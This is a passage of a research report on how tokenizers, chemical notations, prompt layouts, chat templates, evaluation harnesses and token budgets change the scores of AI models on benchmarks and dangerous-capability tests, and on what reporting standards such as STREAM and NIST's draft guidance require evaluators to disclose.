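Because the models are nearly identical apart from their tokenizers, differences within a column are model-by-format interactions caused by the tokenizer. These differences can be large, and no tokenizer is best for every format. XGLM's tokenizer does well on decorative letters because it converts them to plain ones before splitting the text. TokenMonster's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, all from English text. The researchers suspect that it does well because it tends to split a word the same way wherever the word occurs. Its model also scored lower on the original questions.

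The figures for scientific notation come from variations on only 44 questions, so small gaps in that column mean little. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 are within 0.04 of each other. The larger differences involve less common tokenizers and Mistral AI's Tekken.

The models also trained on different amounts of text, because each was given about 100 billion tokens, which came to 100 gigabytes for ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. To check whether this explained the differences in robustness, the researchers trained four models on equal amounts of text, and they concluded that it didn't. Model size also made little difference. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their scores on average. But all of these were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, whereas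 most models people use have had further training.

### Retraining a model with chemistry tokens

Kalamkar and colleagues tested how their extended vocabulary, which cut the median SMILES string from 41 tokens to 10, affected task scores. They continued training Llama 3 8B on a mixture of chemistry and general text, once with the original vocabulary and once with the extended one, making a single pass through the data each time. The table shows how often each version's answers were exactly right.

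| Task | Original vocabulary | Extended vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 4.9% | 61.7% |
| IUPAC name to SMILES | 4.6% | 56.6% |
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| IUPAC name to molecular formula | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| SMILES to molecular formula | 11.9% | 2.6% |

A plausible explanation for the one decline is that a model has to count the atoms of every element to write a formula from a SMILES string. In the extended vocabulary, the whole string for toluene is one token, so the model can't count its seven carbons and must have memorised the number. Longer tokens may help with reactions because much of a molecule usually passes through a reaction unchanged, and the model can copy that part in a few tokens.

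The gains on the other tasks are very large, perhaps suspiciously so. The retraining text included instruction examples for the same kinds of task, yet the version with the original vocabulary still predicted fewer than one product in twenty. Something other than the tokenizer, such as too little training, may have limited its performance. Kalamkar and colleagues report only one run of each version, so their experiment is better evidence that chemistry tokens speed up learning than that a model needs them. Retraining also made solubility predictions worse, with both retrained versions having more than twice the error of the Llama 3 model they started from.

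*FORGE* (2026) gave Qwen3 separate tokens for single atoms, bonds and ring digits, so that a fragment of a molecule is split the same way wherever it appears, which the standard tokenizer doesn't guarantee. The retokenized model did better on all 13 ranking tasks kept out of its training.

If longer tokens help in one experiment and shorter ones in another, length probably isn't the most important factor. Neither vocabulary splits an atom across tokens. Kalamkar and colleagues divided each string into atoms before merging anything, so even their long tokens contain only whole atoms. By contrast, Llama 3's original tokenizer splits `[C@@H]`, a single carbon with its hydrogen, into four tokens.

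Results from small specialist models suggest the opposite. In *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models*, Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan (2024) trained 18 models of 25 million parameters from scratch, using 11 tokenizers and three ways of encoding molecules, then fine-tuned them to predict chemical properties. They report that the encoding had a negligible effect on performance, and that the tokenizer apparently did too. The exceptions were tokenizers that can't represent every molecule. These replace anything missing from their vocabulary with an "unknown" token, which destroys information. For two chemistry tokenizers, "unknown" made up 19% of the tokens on a standard set of molecules and about half on a set of metal compounds.

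These models were trained only on molecules, about 245 million of them, all in the same encoding and with the same split. A general-purpose model trains mostly on other text. A model may be able to learn almost any reversible split given enough examples, and the tokenizer may matter more when examples are scarce. That would explain why the effect was negligible here but large for Llama 3, though the experiments also differed in model size and in their tasks.

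A developer who reports only "a chemistry tokenizer" omits details that can greatly change how the same text is split. Heidenreich (2026), in *Where to Cut, How Deep*, compared byte-pair encoding with its main alternative, Unigram, which starts from a large vocabulary and removes the entries that contribute least. Heidenreich trained both on the same SMILES strings with the same target vocabulary size, in 22 matched pairs. Of all the multi-character entries in either vocabulary, at most 16% appeared in both. Unigram also produced 29 to 41% more tokens per molecule. For 80 to 99% of molecules, it placed a boundary everywhere byte-pair encoding did and added more. Heidenreich trained no language models, so the study can't show whether these differences affect what a model gets right.

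### One model, several splits

With an open-weight model, researchers can change the input tokens without retraining, which would also change the model itself. A vocabulary may contain tokens for "cat", "at" and each single letter, so the same word can be entered as "cat", "c" + "at", or "c" + "a" + "t". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the text split in the standard way, at random into smaller pieces, and into single characters.

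| Model | Share of its score kept, random split | Share kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen did strikingly well, given that these models had never trained on such splits. The drops in score probably overstate the effect of ordinary tokenizer differences, because in a normal test each model receives the split it trained on. The drops also differed greatly between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen led Llama by 3.5 points with standard tokens and by 20.2 points with single characters.

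The tolerance comes from instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models text tokenized as single characters, the models wrote garbled replies, apparently because they treated the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitated them. Instruction-tuned models also treated them as misspellings but answered fluently. The base models in *TokSuite* may therefore be more sensitive to unusual tokens than the instruction-tuned models in most dangerous-capability evaluations.

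On some tasks, a non-standard split worked better. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991, 3. The researchers grouped them from the right, as people do when they write commas, to get 8, 492, 079, 913. For the other tasks, they split the text into single characters.

| Llama 3.1 8B, share correct | Standard split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |
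| Say what a piece of code does | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |

The model's accuracy on long sums nearly doubled without further training, so the standard split had made it look much worse at arithmetic than it was. A user could get the better result by typing the numbers with commas, which also makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right. The gain on code is relevant to cyber tests, although describing a short program is much easier than finding a flaw in one.

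Zheng and colleagues didn't test molecules, DNA or proteins. Sequences seem likely to cause trouble, because a tokenizer built from ordinary text may join neighbouring letters that happen to form a common piece of a word. In a protein sequence, each letter is a separate amino acid, and changing one can move the token boundaries around it.

Some evidence comes from models that read only DNA. *DNACHUNKER* (2026) describes one that learns where to divide a sequence. It split short functional patterns into 1.22 tokens on average, compared with 2.47 for byte-pair encoding and 2.32 for fixed six-letter blocks. Its lead over the byte-pair version was only 0.015 after training on the human genome but 0.073 after training on many species. Because the benefit depended so heavily on the training data, the same figures may not hold for a general-purpose model.

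### Models for which "tokenizer" is hard to report

If model reports had a "tokenizer" field, a name such as "Llama 3" would often be enough for an outsider to reproduce the split, though not for every model.

Byte-level tokenization can be the easiest kind to describe or the hardest. ByT5 has 259 vocabulary entries, little more than one for each possible byte, so "bytes" is an almost complete description of its tokenizer. The glutamic acid string would always be 23 tokens, one per character. But some newer models group bytes into longer units by rules they learn in training, much as *DNACHUNKER* does with DNA. Altıntaş and colleagues left such models out of their comparison because the tokenizer is part of the architecture. These models have no separate vocabulary to name, and how they divide a text depends only on the exact model version.

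A separate part of the model, not the text tokenizer, divides images into patches, and the number of patches usually depends on the image's size. Deng and Morris found that drawings of molecules took up more tokens in Qwen3 models than any text notation they tested. For a question with a drawing, the name of the text tokenizer covers only the words. A reader would also need the image's resolution and any resizing done before the model received it.

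A tokenizer can also change between two versions of a model, as it did with Claude Opus 4.7. "The Claude tokenizer" is then ambiguous, and if the new version scores differently on the same items, the tokenizer is one of many possible causes. The name of a vocabulary doesn't always determine the split either, because there can be separate rules for grouping digits or converting unusual characters. According to Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training DeepSeek-V3. SMILES strings contain many such tokens, so that model may be less sensitive to how its tokenizer splits them.

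Finally, some tokenizers can't represent the whole input. T5's tokenizer, from an older Google model, has no token for curly brackets, so a model that uses it would receive damaged versions of any MolJSON file or C program. General-purpose tokenizers today rarely have this problem, but Wadell and colleagues found it in many specialised chemistry models. Evaluators testing these models should check for unknown tokens before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

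### How much of the notation effect is tokenization?

Tokenization probably explains the smaller part of the differences between notations, though nobody can yet say exactly how much. On the shortest-path questions, GPT-5 did best with MolJSON, then SMILES, then IUPAC names. It used the same tokenizer for all three, but the notations also differ in what they state explicitly and in how often they appear in training data.

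Short token sequences are not enough for a good result. Deng and Morris found that SMILES, SELFIES and IUPAC names are all fairly compact inputs under Qwen3's tokenizer. But in the study by Raja and colleagues, SELFIES was the least successful notation, and CML, which is much longer, was the most successful. Removing multi-character tokens does not help much either. The byte-level model in *TokSuite* lost 0.29 of its score on scientific notation, about the same as the average for all 14 models.

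Training can also change results greatly without changing the tokenizer. When Deng and Morris trained Qwen3 models to convert between notations, the models' average score on the main tasks of Raja and colleagues' benchmark rose by 28% relative to the original models. *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek were poor at reading structures from SMILES strings, while Llama and Qwen models did far better after fine-tuning on such tasks. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer alone, so the way it split the strings can't have prevented the models from improving.

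Familiarity doesn't explain everything either. Raja and colleagues take the success of MolJSON, which was new to the models, as evidence that performance depends on how easily a model can work out the structure from the text. Their argument is a little weaker than it looks, because MolJSON is based on JSON, a general data format that the models had certainly seen often.

Tokenization is likely to matter most when a model has to count or compare individual characters. Yet splitting words into single characters improved Llama 3.1's letter counting by only 7 points, while switching from SMILES to InChI improved GPT-5.4 Mini's atom counting by 18.5 points. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ and InChI includes the molecular formula.

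An evaluator could directly test, with fairly little effort, whether tokenization causes the gap between SMILES and CML scores on the atom-counting questions. They would give an open-weight model the SMILES strings with the standard split and again with one token per character, then compare both scores with those for CML, which doesn't include the formula. If the finer split closed most of the gap, tokenization would be the main cause for that model and task. If the gap remained, the evaluator would have to look for the cause in the notation itself and the model's training.

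## Prompt templates, chat templates and limits counted in tokens

In 2023, two evaluators gave LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, the same questions in the same notation and got scores 15 points apart. They used different wording around each question, and their software read the answers differently. The tokenizer was the same each time, so it can't explain the gap.

### How much layout alone can change a score

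In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of a prompt, without changing its meaning. They wrote a small grammar covering the labels (such as "Passage" and "Answer"), the punctuation after each label, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. Their measure, the spread, is the model's accuracy on a task with the best layout minus its accuracy with the worst.

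Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread, the search method in the paper, found the spread to within 1 point with 51,200. It searches first for the best layout and then for the worst, each time trying layouts on small batches of items and giving more batches to those that look promising. Dividing the 51,200 answers evenly among the layouts gave an error of 4 points.

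With only ten random prompt layouts per task, the median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points across 53 tasks, and the spread exceeded 70 points on several. In one task, the model had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Replacing the colons after the two labels in the prompt with spaces raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the 4.3% score does not show what the model knew.

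Those scores come from comparing the probabilities the model gave to the valid answers. The researchers also scored the text the model wrote, by checking whether it began with the right answer. Under that rule the ranking reversed, and the layout with colons did better (61.2% accuracy, against 33.2% without them).

Spreads were also larger when the researchers scored the text the models wrote, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. One reason is that some layouts led models to write something that wasn't among the options. For the Falcon models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was above 0.93. An evaluator who counts invalid answers separately can see when this happens.

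A layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. When one model did worse with layout 1 than with layout 2, a second model did too in only 56 to 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The highest figure was for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Changing the layout can therefore reverse the ranking of two models. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points with a different layout. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

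### Are newer models less sensitive?

Studies from 2025 found effects at least as large by varying different parts of the prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The gap between the best and worst scores was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the character.

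GPT-4o scored 78.6% when "@" separated the examples in the prompt and 33.0% when "?" did. Its average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme case and most choices would have lowered the score much less. On a test of common sense, the spread was 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70B version, so the larger model wasn't steadier. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

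Su and colleagues offer one possible explanation for why a single character can matter so much. They found that good separators directed more of the model's attention to the relevant parts of the examples. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 ways to alter a prompt, gives a broader explanation, which is that an edit that keeps the meaning can still change the token sequence and make it unlike the text the model saw in training.

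*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 instruction wordings, 7 separators, 6 ways of labelling the options, 6 orders for the options, and prompts with and without solved examples to make 6,552 versions of each question. It used 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and collected 250 million answers from five small open-weight models.

In the most extreme result, one model, OLMoE, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on the same test, depending on the prompt. This range probably overstates the effect of layout, because one of the six option orders always puts the correct option first, and a model that tends to pick the first option would get nearly everything right with it. Averages are a better guide: with everything else averaged out, changing the instruction wording moved Mistral's accuracy by 8 points. OLMoE did best when Greek letters labelled the options, while Mistral did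 better with two other kinds of label.

Scores varied less when prompts included solved examples, but Habba and colleagues still found ranges of more than 20 points on every dataset they plotted. They also found that Mistral did unusually well with the benchmark's original wording in 35 of 57 MMLU subjects, perhaps because it had seen that wording often in training. A private hazard test has no such familiar wording, so models may score lower on it for that reason alone.

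These studies show no sign that sensitivity shrank between 2023 and 2025. But the models in both 2025 studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't settle the matter for current reasoning models. Those may well be less sensitive, because they work through a question before answering, and a prompt without solved examples has no separator to get wrong. However, Anthropic's advice to re-tune old prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that wording still matters.

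Repeating the experiments would take little programming with a tool such as *perturber*, which needs a second model to write only 16 of its 68 alterations. Cost is a bigger obstacle. *DOVE* would have cost more than $25,000 in rented computing for small models, and it excluded closed models as too expensive.

### One model, several harnesses

Users noticed that a public leaderboard gave LLaMA 65B a much lower MMLU score than Meta's paper did. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, describes in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* how it repeated the test with three pieces of software: the code from MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the harness the leaderboard used, from the research group EleutherAI.

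| MMLU, share correct | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM but lost to it by 3.9 points under the EleutherAI harness. GPT-NeoX-20B scored more than 7 points higher under the EleutherAI harness than under the other two implementations, where it scored close to chance.

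The prompts looked almost the same. The EleutherAI version left out an opening line that named the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring rules differed more:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters A, B, C and D.
- HELM had the model write a letter.
- The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and its text.

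Layout and scoring changed together, so the table doesn't separate their effects. Scoring probably caused most of the difference, because the original code and HELM also differed slightly in layout but still produced closely matching scores.

The EleutherAI rule can also make the score depend on the tokenizer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. A harness can compensate by averaging over the number of tokens, but that number depends on how the tokenizer splits the answer. The same settings can therefore apply slightly different scoring rules to models with different tokenizers.

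EleutherAI later changed its code to match the original. The same kind of discrepancy can still arise in hazard testing, because WMDP also consists of four-option questions, which developers can score in any of these ways.

Using the same harness doesn't guarantee the same result. In *Every Eval Ever*, a paper that introduces a shared file format for test results, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared the new scores with HELM's published ones, item by item.

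The two runs could not be compared on one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Both runs had 1,000 questions with matching ID numbers, but they had no questions in common. A different version of a data-handling library had put the listings in a different order, so the same random selection picked different ones. The researchers caught this because they matched questions by content rather than ID.

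HELM published a score of zero for the model Pythia on a reasoning benchmark. The company that hosted Pythia for that run returned answers that each began with a line break. HELM used a line break as its stop sequence, the signal to cut off an answer, so it scored only empty strings. When Batzner and colleagues ran Pythia on their own machines, it scored low but above zero. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same fault would have made the model appear to have no dangerous capabilities.

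Chance explained some of the other differences. On a test of factual knowledge, the two runs agreed on about 92% of scores, which is plausible because the settings made the models choose their words partly at random. The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether the few remaining disagreements came from the model file, its numerical precision, the tokenizer or the software that ran the model.

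### Faulty chat templates and degraded serving

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model has to apply its chat template, and can get this wrong by leaving the template out, using another model's or applying it twice. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) measured the effect of leaving it out by testing seven open-weight chat models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. All seven scored higher with their template. The gain varied by model, and for Zephyr 7B it was 39 points, far more than the statistical uncertainty of about 4. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions, which chat training teaches directly, so leaving out the template could lower scores much less on a test of biological knowledge.

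*Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), lists misconfigured chat templates among the causes of degraded serving. Degraded serving means that the model an evaluator reaches works less well than the one its developer released. Other causes are bugs in the software that runs the model and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A commercial host may also allow a shorter context, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

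The guide suggests first trying a small exploratory set of two to five items, checking that the results are broadly consistent with published scores, and investigating any large gap. A set that small is enough to spot garbled answers but not a moderate loss of ability, because a model that gets three of five items right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A private hazard test may also have no published score for comparison. An evaluator could instead run a few hundred questions from a public test through the same host, with the same template, and compare the score with the developer's.

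Most of these faults lower a model's score. In most kinds of testing, a developer would notice and complain, but a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is good news for the developer, so there is less pressure to find the fault.

### Why tokens are not a common unit

Evaluators often state limits in tokens, whether on a model's input, the length of an answer, or total usage on a cyber task. The same limit can allow different amounts of text for different models.

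Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, which Anthropic says multiplied token counts by 1.0 to 1.35. In a hypothetical cyber task with a budget of 1 million tokens, the model issues a command and reads the output at each step, for a total of 8,000 characters. At four characters per token, each step uses 2,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and, at the top of Anthropic's range, 2,700 under the new one.

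| What counts towards the budget | Steps, old tokenizer | Steps, new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new text at each step | 500 | 370 |
| The whole transcript, which the harness sends again at each step | 31 | 26 |

The model gets 26% fewer steps with the new tokenizer under one counting rule and 16% fewer under the other. The counting rule matters far more than the tokenizer, so a developer who reports "a budget of 1 million tokens" without saying which tokens count has left out the more important of the two.

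There is no simple correction for the tokenizer because the ratio varies by task. A newer model may also solve a task in fewer steps or write less per step.

The UK AI Security Institute has published evidence that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they have larger token budgets, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to this evidence. If a model is still improving when its budget runs out, its score partly reflects the budget. An evaluator can check for this by running the test with several budgets. If doubling the budget barely raises the score, a 35% difference in token counts won't affect it much either.

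The content of a task can change how much text a token holds even more than a new tokenizer does. Llama 3's tokenizer uses seven tokens for the ten hexadecimal characters that spell "Hello". At that rate, a context of 200,000 tokens would hold about 286,000 characters of hexadecimal, or 143,000 bytes of a program. The same context would hold about 800,000 characters of ordinary English.

Caps on answer length work the same way. *ChemDIRT* limited most models to 128 tokens per answer, which fits three SMILES strings of median length under Llama 3's original tokenizer and twelve under the version with added chemistry tokens.

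Token counts also affect perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. To calculate it, one adds up the model's loss over the whole text (*L*), divides by the number of units (*N*) and takes the exponential, *e*^(*L*/*N*). Lower is better. Researchers often use it to check how much a compressed model has lost, and an evaluator could use it to look for degraded serving. But some software counts tokens as the units and other software counts words. Batzner and colleagues compared the two on the same text:

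| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |

They state that the total loss is the same in both columns, and the last column follows from that. A reader who saw 5.47 in one paper and 8.79 in another might conclude that the second paper's Llama model was damaged, when only the divisor had changed.

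Comparing models by per-token perplexity is unfair when their tokenizers differ. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. Llama's tokenizer splits the text into more tokens, so the same total loss gives a lower average per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or bytes avoids this, because those counts are the same for every model.

### The same prompt or each model's best prompt

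Evaluators disagree about whether every model should get the same prompt or the one that suits it best. When Stanford's HELM team retested models on MMLU in 2024, it used the same prompts and the same five solved examples for every model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes one exception, Claude, which got different prompts. The team published the prompts, the examples and the models' answers, and compared its scores with the developers' own.

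A shared prompt is useful for comparing models, or versions of one model over time, because nobody can gain a few points by spending longer on the wording, and an outsider can repeat the test. But formats that suit one model often don't suit another, so any single format may favour one of them by accident. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats. This need not be expensive, since their search over 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average with GPT-3.5.

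The case for using the best prompt is much stronger when the purpose is to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. A person who wants that help can rephrase a question as often as they like, and a bad prompt can make a capable model look safe. If MMLU were a hazard test with a danger threshold of 50%, GPT-4o would score well below the threshold with a question mark between the solved examples and far above it with "@".

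One developer may spend a month searching for the best prompt and another an afternoon, and a developer who would prefer a low score has little reason to search hard. The search can also inflate the score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of ten prompt layouts, and the evaluator tries them all on the same 100 items. If the ten results were independent, the highest would average about 58% by chance. Results on the same items tend to rise and fall together, so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero.

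To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning. With a 100-item hazard test, that would leave 20 to 30 items for the result, and a score of 50% on 25 items has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Evaluators with small tests would do better to tune on similar items from a public test and keep the private ones for the final score.

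Evaluators can also search for prompts more efficiently by choosing the best wording, separator and labels separately. With a limited number of trials, Habba and colleagues got better prompts this way than by taking the best complete prompt they had seen.

The network's guide usefully distinguishes producing answers from grading them. Grading should be the same for every model. Whether the prompts should be the same depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. For a decision about a danger threshold, the main result should come from each model's best prompt. A second score with a shared prompt would let readers compare developers, and it takes little extra work once the test is running.

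Whether the evaluator uses one shared prompt or the best prompt for each model, readers need the full prompt template with any solved examples, the chat template and system message, the stop sequence, the scoring rule, the host, the token limits, and which tokens count towards those limits. For a shared prompt, the evaluator should also say who wrote it and whether they developed it on one of the models in the comparison. For a best prompt, readers also need to know how many versions the evaluator tried on each model, on which items, and how the model scored before any tuning.

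## What reporting standards ask for and what published reports disclose

Several groups have written voluntary standards for running and reporting tests of AI models. One of these standards, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is specific to dangerous-capability evaluations in chemistry and biology. It lists 28 criteria for a good model report, written with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it meets the minimum requirements and a whole point if it also meets those for full credit.

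STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer can get full marks for describing a bad test well. Only information in the model report itself counts. A developer gets no credit for the notation of a public test if only the paper that introduced the test describes it.

### What a developer has to publish under STREAM

For each test, the developer must publish at least one example item with a sample answer. For full credit, they must also state whether the example is typical in difficulty and in relevance to the threat. The example is where a reader is most likely to see the notation, but one item is weak evidence about the rest. If half the items in a chemistry test use SMILES and half use names, a randomly chosen example will use a name half the time and give no hint that the SMILES items exist. Three random examples would miss them one time in eight. The developer may also redact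 sensitive parts of the example, which are likely to be the technical content whose notation the reader wants to see.

Another criterion covers the form of the model's answer. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a complete genetic sequence in FASTA, a common text format for DNA and proteins. The criterion does not cover the notation used in the question. The developer should also explain what "accuracy" means if readers could misunderstand it, for example whether an answer has to match the key exactly.

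To receive full credit, a developer that departs from the method a test's designers recommend must acknowledge the change and briefly justify it. This rule arguably covers rewriting the chemical names in a public test as SMILES strings. It does not apply to a private test, because the developer is also the designer and there is no recommended format to depart from.

The elicitation criterion is the most relevant one for prompts. At minimum, the developer must briefly describe how they prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and which tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) they used. For full credit, they must also describe how they designed the prompts, the limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature, and provide some example prompts "if possible". The requirement for grading prompts is stricter, since full credit requires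 an example whenever an AI model marks the answers, without the "if possible" qualification.

The sample text for this criterion gives a limit of 16,384 tokens per response, twice the imaginary developer's usual limit. A real developer could write the same sentence and get credit for it without saying whether hidden reasoning counts towards the limit or, for a cyber task, whether the transcript counts again at each step.

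STREAM also covers results under alternative conditions. The developer must either report what happened under major variations that are relevant to safety, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that they tried none. A second run in another notation might well qualify, but nobody has to do one. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with invented results:

| Elicitation | Token and time limit | Sampling | Score |
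|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% |
| Extra scaffolding | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% |
| Extra scaffolding | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% |

The first step changes only the scaffolding and adds 5.3 points. The second step adds 11.1 points, but it changes both the token limit and the sampling, and taking the best of five attempts would probably raise the score by itself. A reader can't tell from this table how much the larger token limit helped. Similarly, to separate the effects of two input-format choices, such as the notation and the prompt template, a developer would need to change them in separate runs.

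A developer could earn full credit for each of these criteria without reporting the notation of most items, the chat template or the tokenizer. STREAM does require the exact model version, which partly makes up for the missing tokenizer. Anyone can use the version to look up the tokenizer of an open-weight model, but only the developer can do so for a closed one.

There are fair reasons for these gaps. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to avoid burdening safety teams and dropped anything whose value to readers wasn't clear. The largest notation experiments, by Raja and colleagues and by Runcie and colleagues, came out in 2026, after STREAM. Many test items also contain only ordinary prose, and a developer could address notation for those in one sentence.

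Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. An extension would need a more detailed criterion at least for token budgets, because cyber tasks can involve hundreds of steps.

### Guidance from governments

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers tests of language models and AI agents. Its three parts deal with choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems.

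NIST accepted comments until 31 March 2026 and asked which important practices were missing. The practice guide of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which cites work as recent as May 2026, still lists AI 800-2 as an initial public draft. In November 2026, the US center, by then renamed CAISSI, requested comments on another draft, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Fixed input formats matter less in uplift trials.

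The network's own guide is strongest on record-keeping. It advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and to record the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the test code, the prompt template, the scoring rules and settings such as temperature. The guide doesn't mention notation or tokenizers, but anyone with a complete log can read the notation from the items. If the tokenizer is public, they can also run it on the logged text to reconstruct most of the tokens.

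The chat template is harder to recover. When an evaluator uses a model through an API, their log normally contains the messages they sent, without the markers the host added when it applied the template. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document the host and any known details of how it runs the model. Those details might include the template, but only if the host discloses it.

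A bigger limitation is that the guide tells evaluators to keep a record of their prompt templates but doesn't tell them to publish it. It does tell them to report the reasoning effort alongside the results. The guide is also written for outside evaluators who use existing tests, so a developer running its own private biology test is outside the intended audience. It leaves agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, to other documents. Tasks such as those in Cybench are therefore outside its main scope, although the network notes that many of the guide's practices apply to agents too.

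*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out general principles for what evaluators of every kind should disclose. For automated tests, it refers readers to the network's guide and AI 800-2.

### A group working on comparability

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, run a working group for people in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States who test the biological capabilities of AI. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes the group's plan to work out which parts of a test evaluators must keep the same for a valid comparison, and which parts they may vary if they report the differences.

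NTI treats a result as the performance of a particular system under a particular procedure. The system includes the model, any system prompts, inference settings, scaffolding, tools and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the resources available for elicitation, the scoring and the baseline. In NTI's example, running the same model with its reasoning effort set to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators don't always report the setting.

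The group acknowledges that better reporting can show that two evaluators used different procedures, but can't establish that both procedures measured the same ability. For example, if one evaluator asks the atom-counting questions in InChI, which includes the formula, and another asks them in SMILES, the two scores measure different skills, even if both reports name the notation.

The group also plans to study how reliable scores are across "comparable task forms". The same question written with a chemical's name and with its SMILES string would fit, though the group's plan doesn't mention notation. Its rules will make such a study harder, because participants may discuss only public information and must not share exact prompts. They could therefore agree that every report should include a prompt template without comparing their own templates in a meeting. A shared reporting template is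 among the group's first planned products.

This is how STREAM, the network's guide and the NTI group's plan treat the five input details:

| Detail | STREAM version 1 | International network's guide | NTI group's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | Visible in one example item, unless redacted | Not mentioned, but visible in complete logs | Not mentioned; "tasks" are part of the procedure |
| Prompt template | Brief description; for full credit, examples "if possible" | Evaluators should record it | Names system prompts, but not the template around each item |
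| Chat template | Not mentioned in the elicitation criterion | Named as a possible fault, but not as something to report | Not mentioned |
| Tokenizer | Only implied by the exact model version | Only implied by the model version | Only implied by the model |
| Token budget | Limit on tokens or time, for full credit | Implied by the settings to record | Implied by the resources for elicitation |

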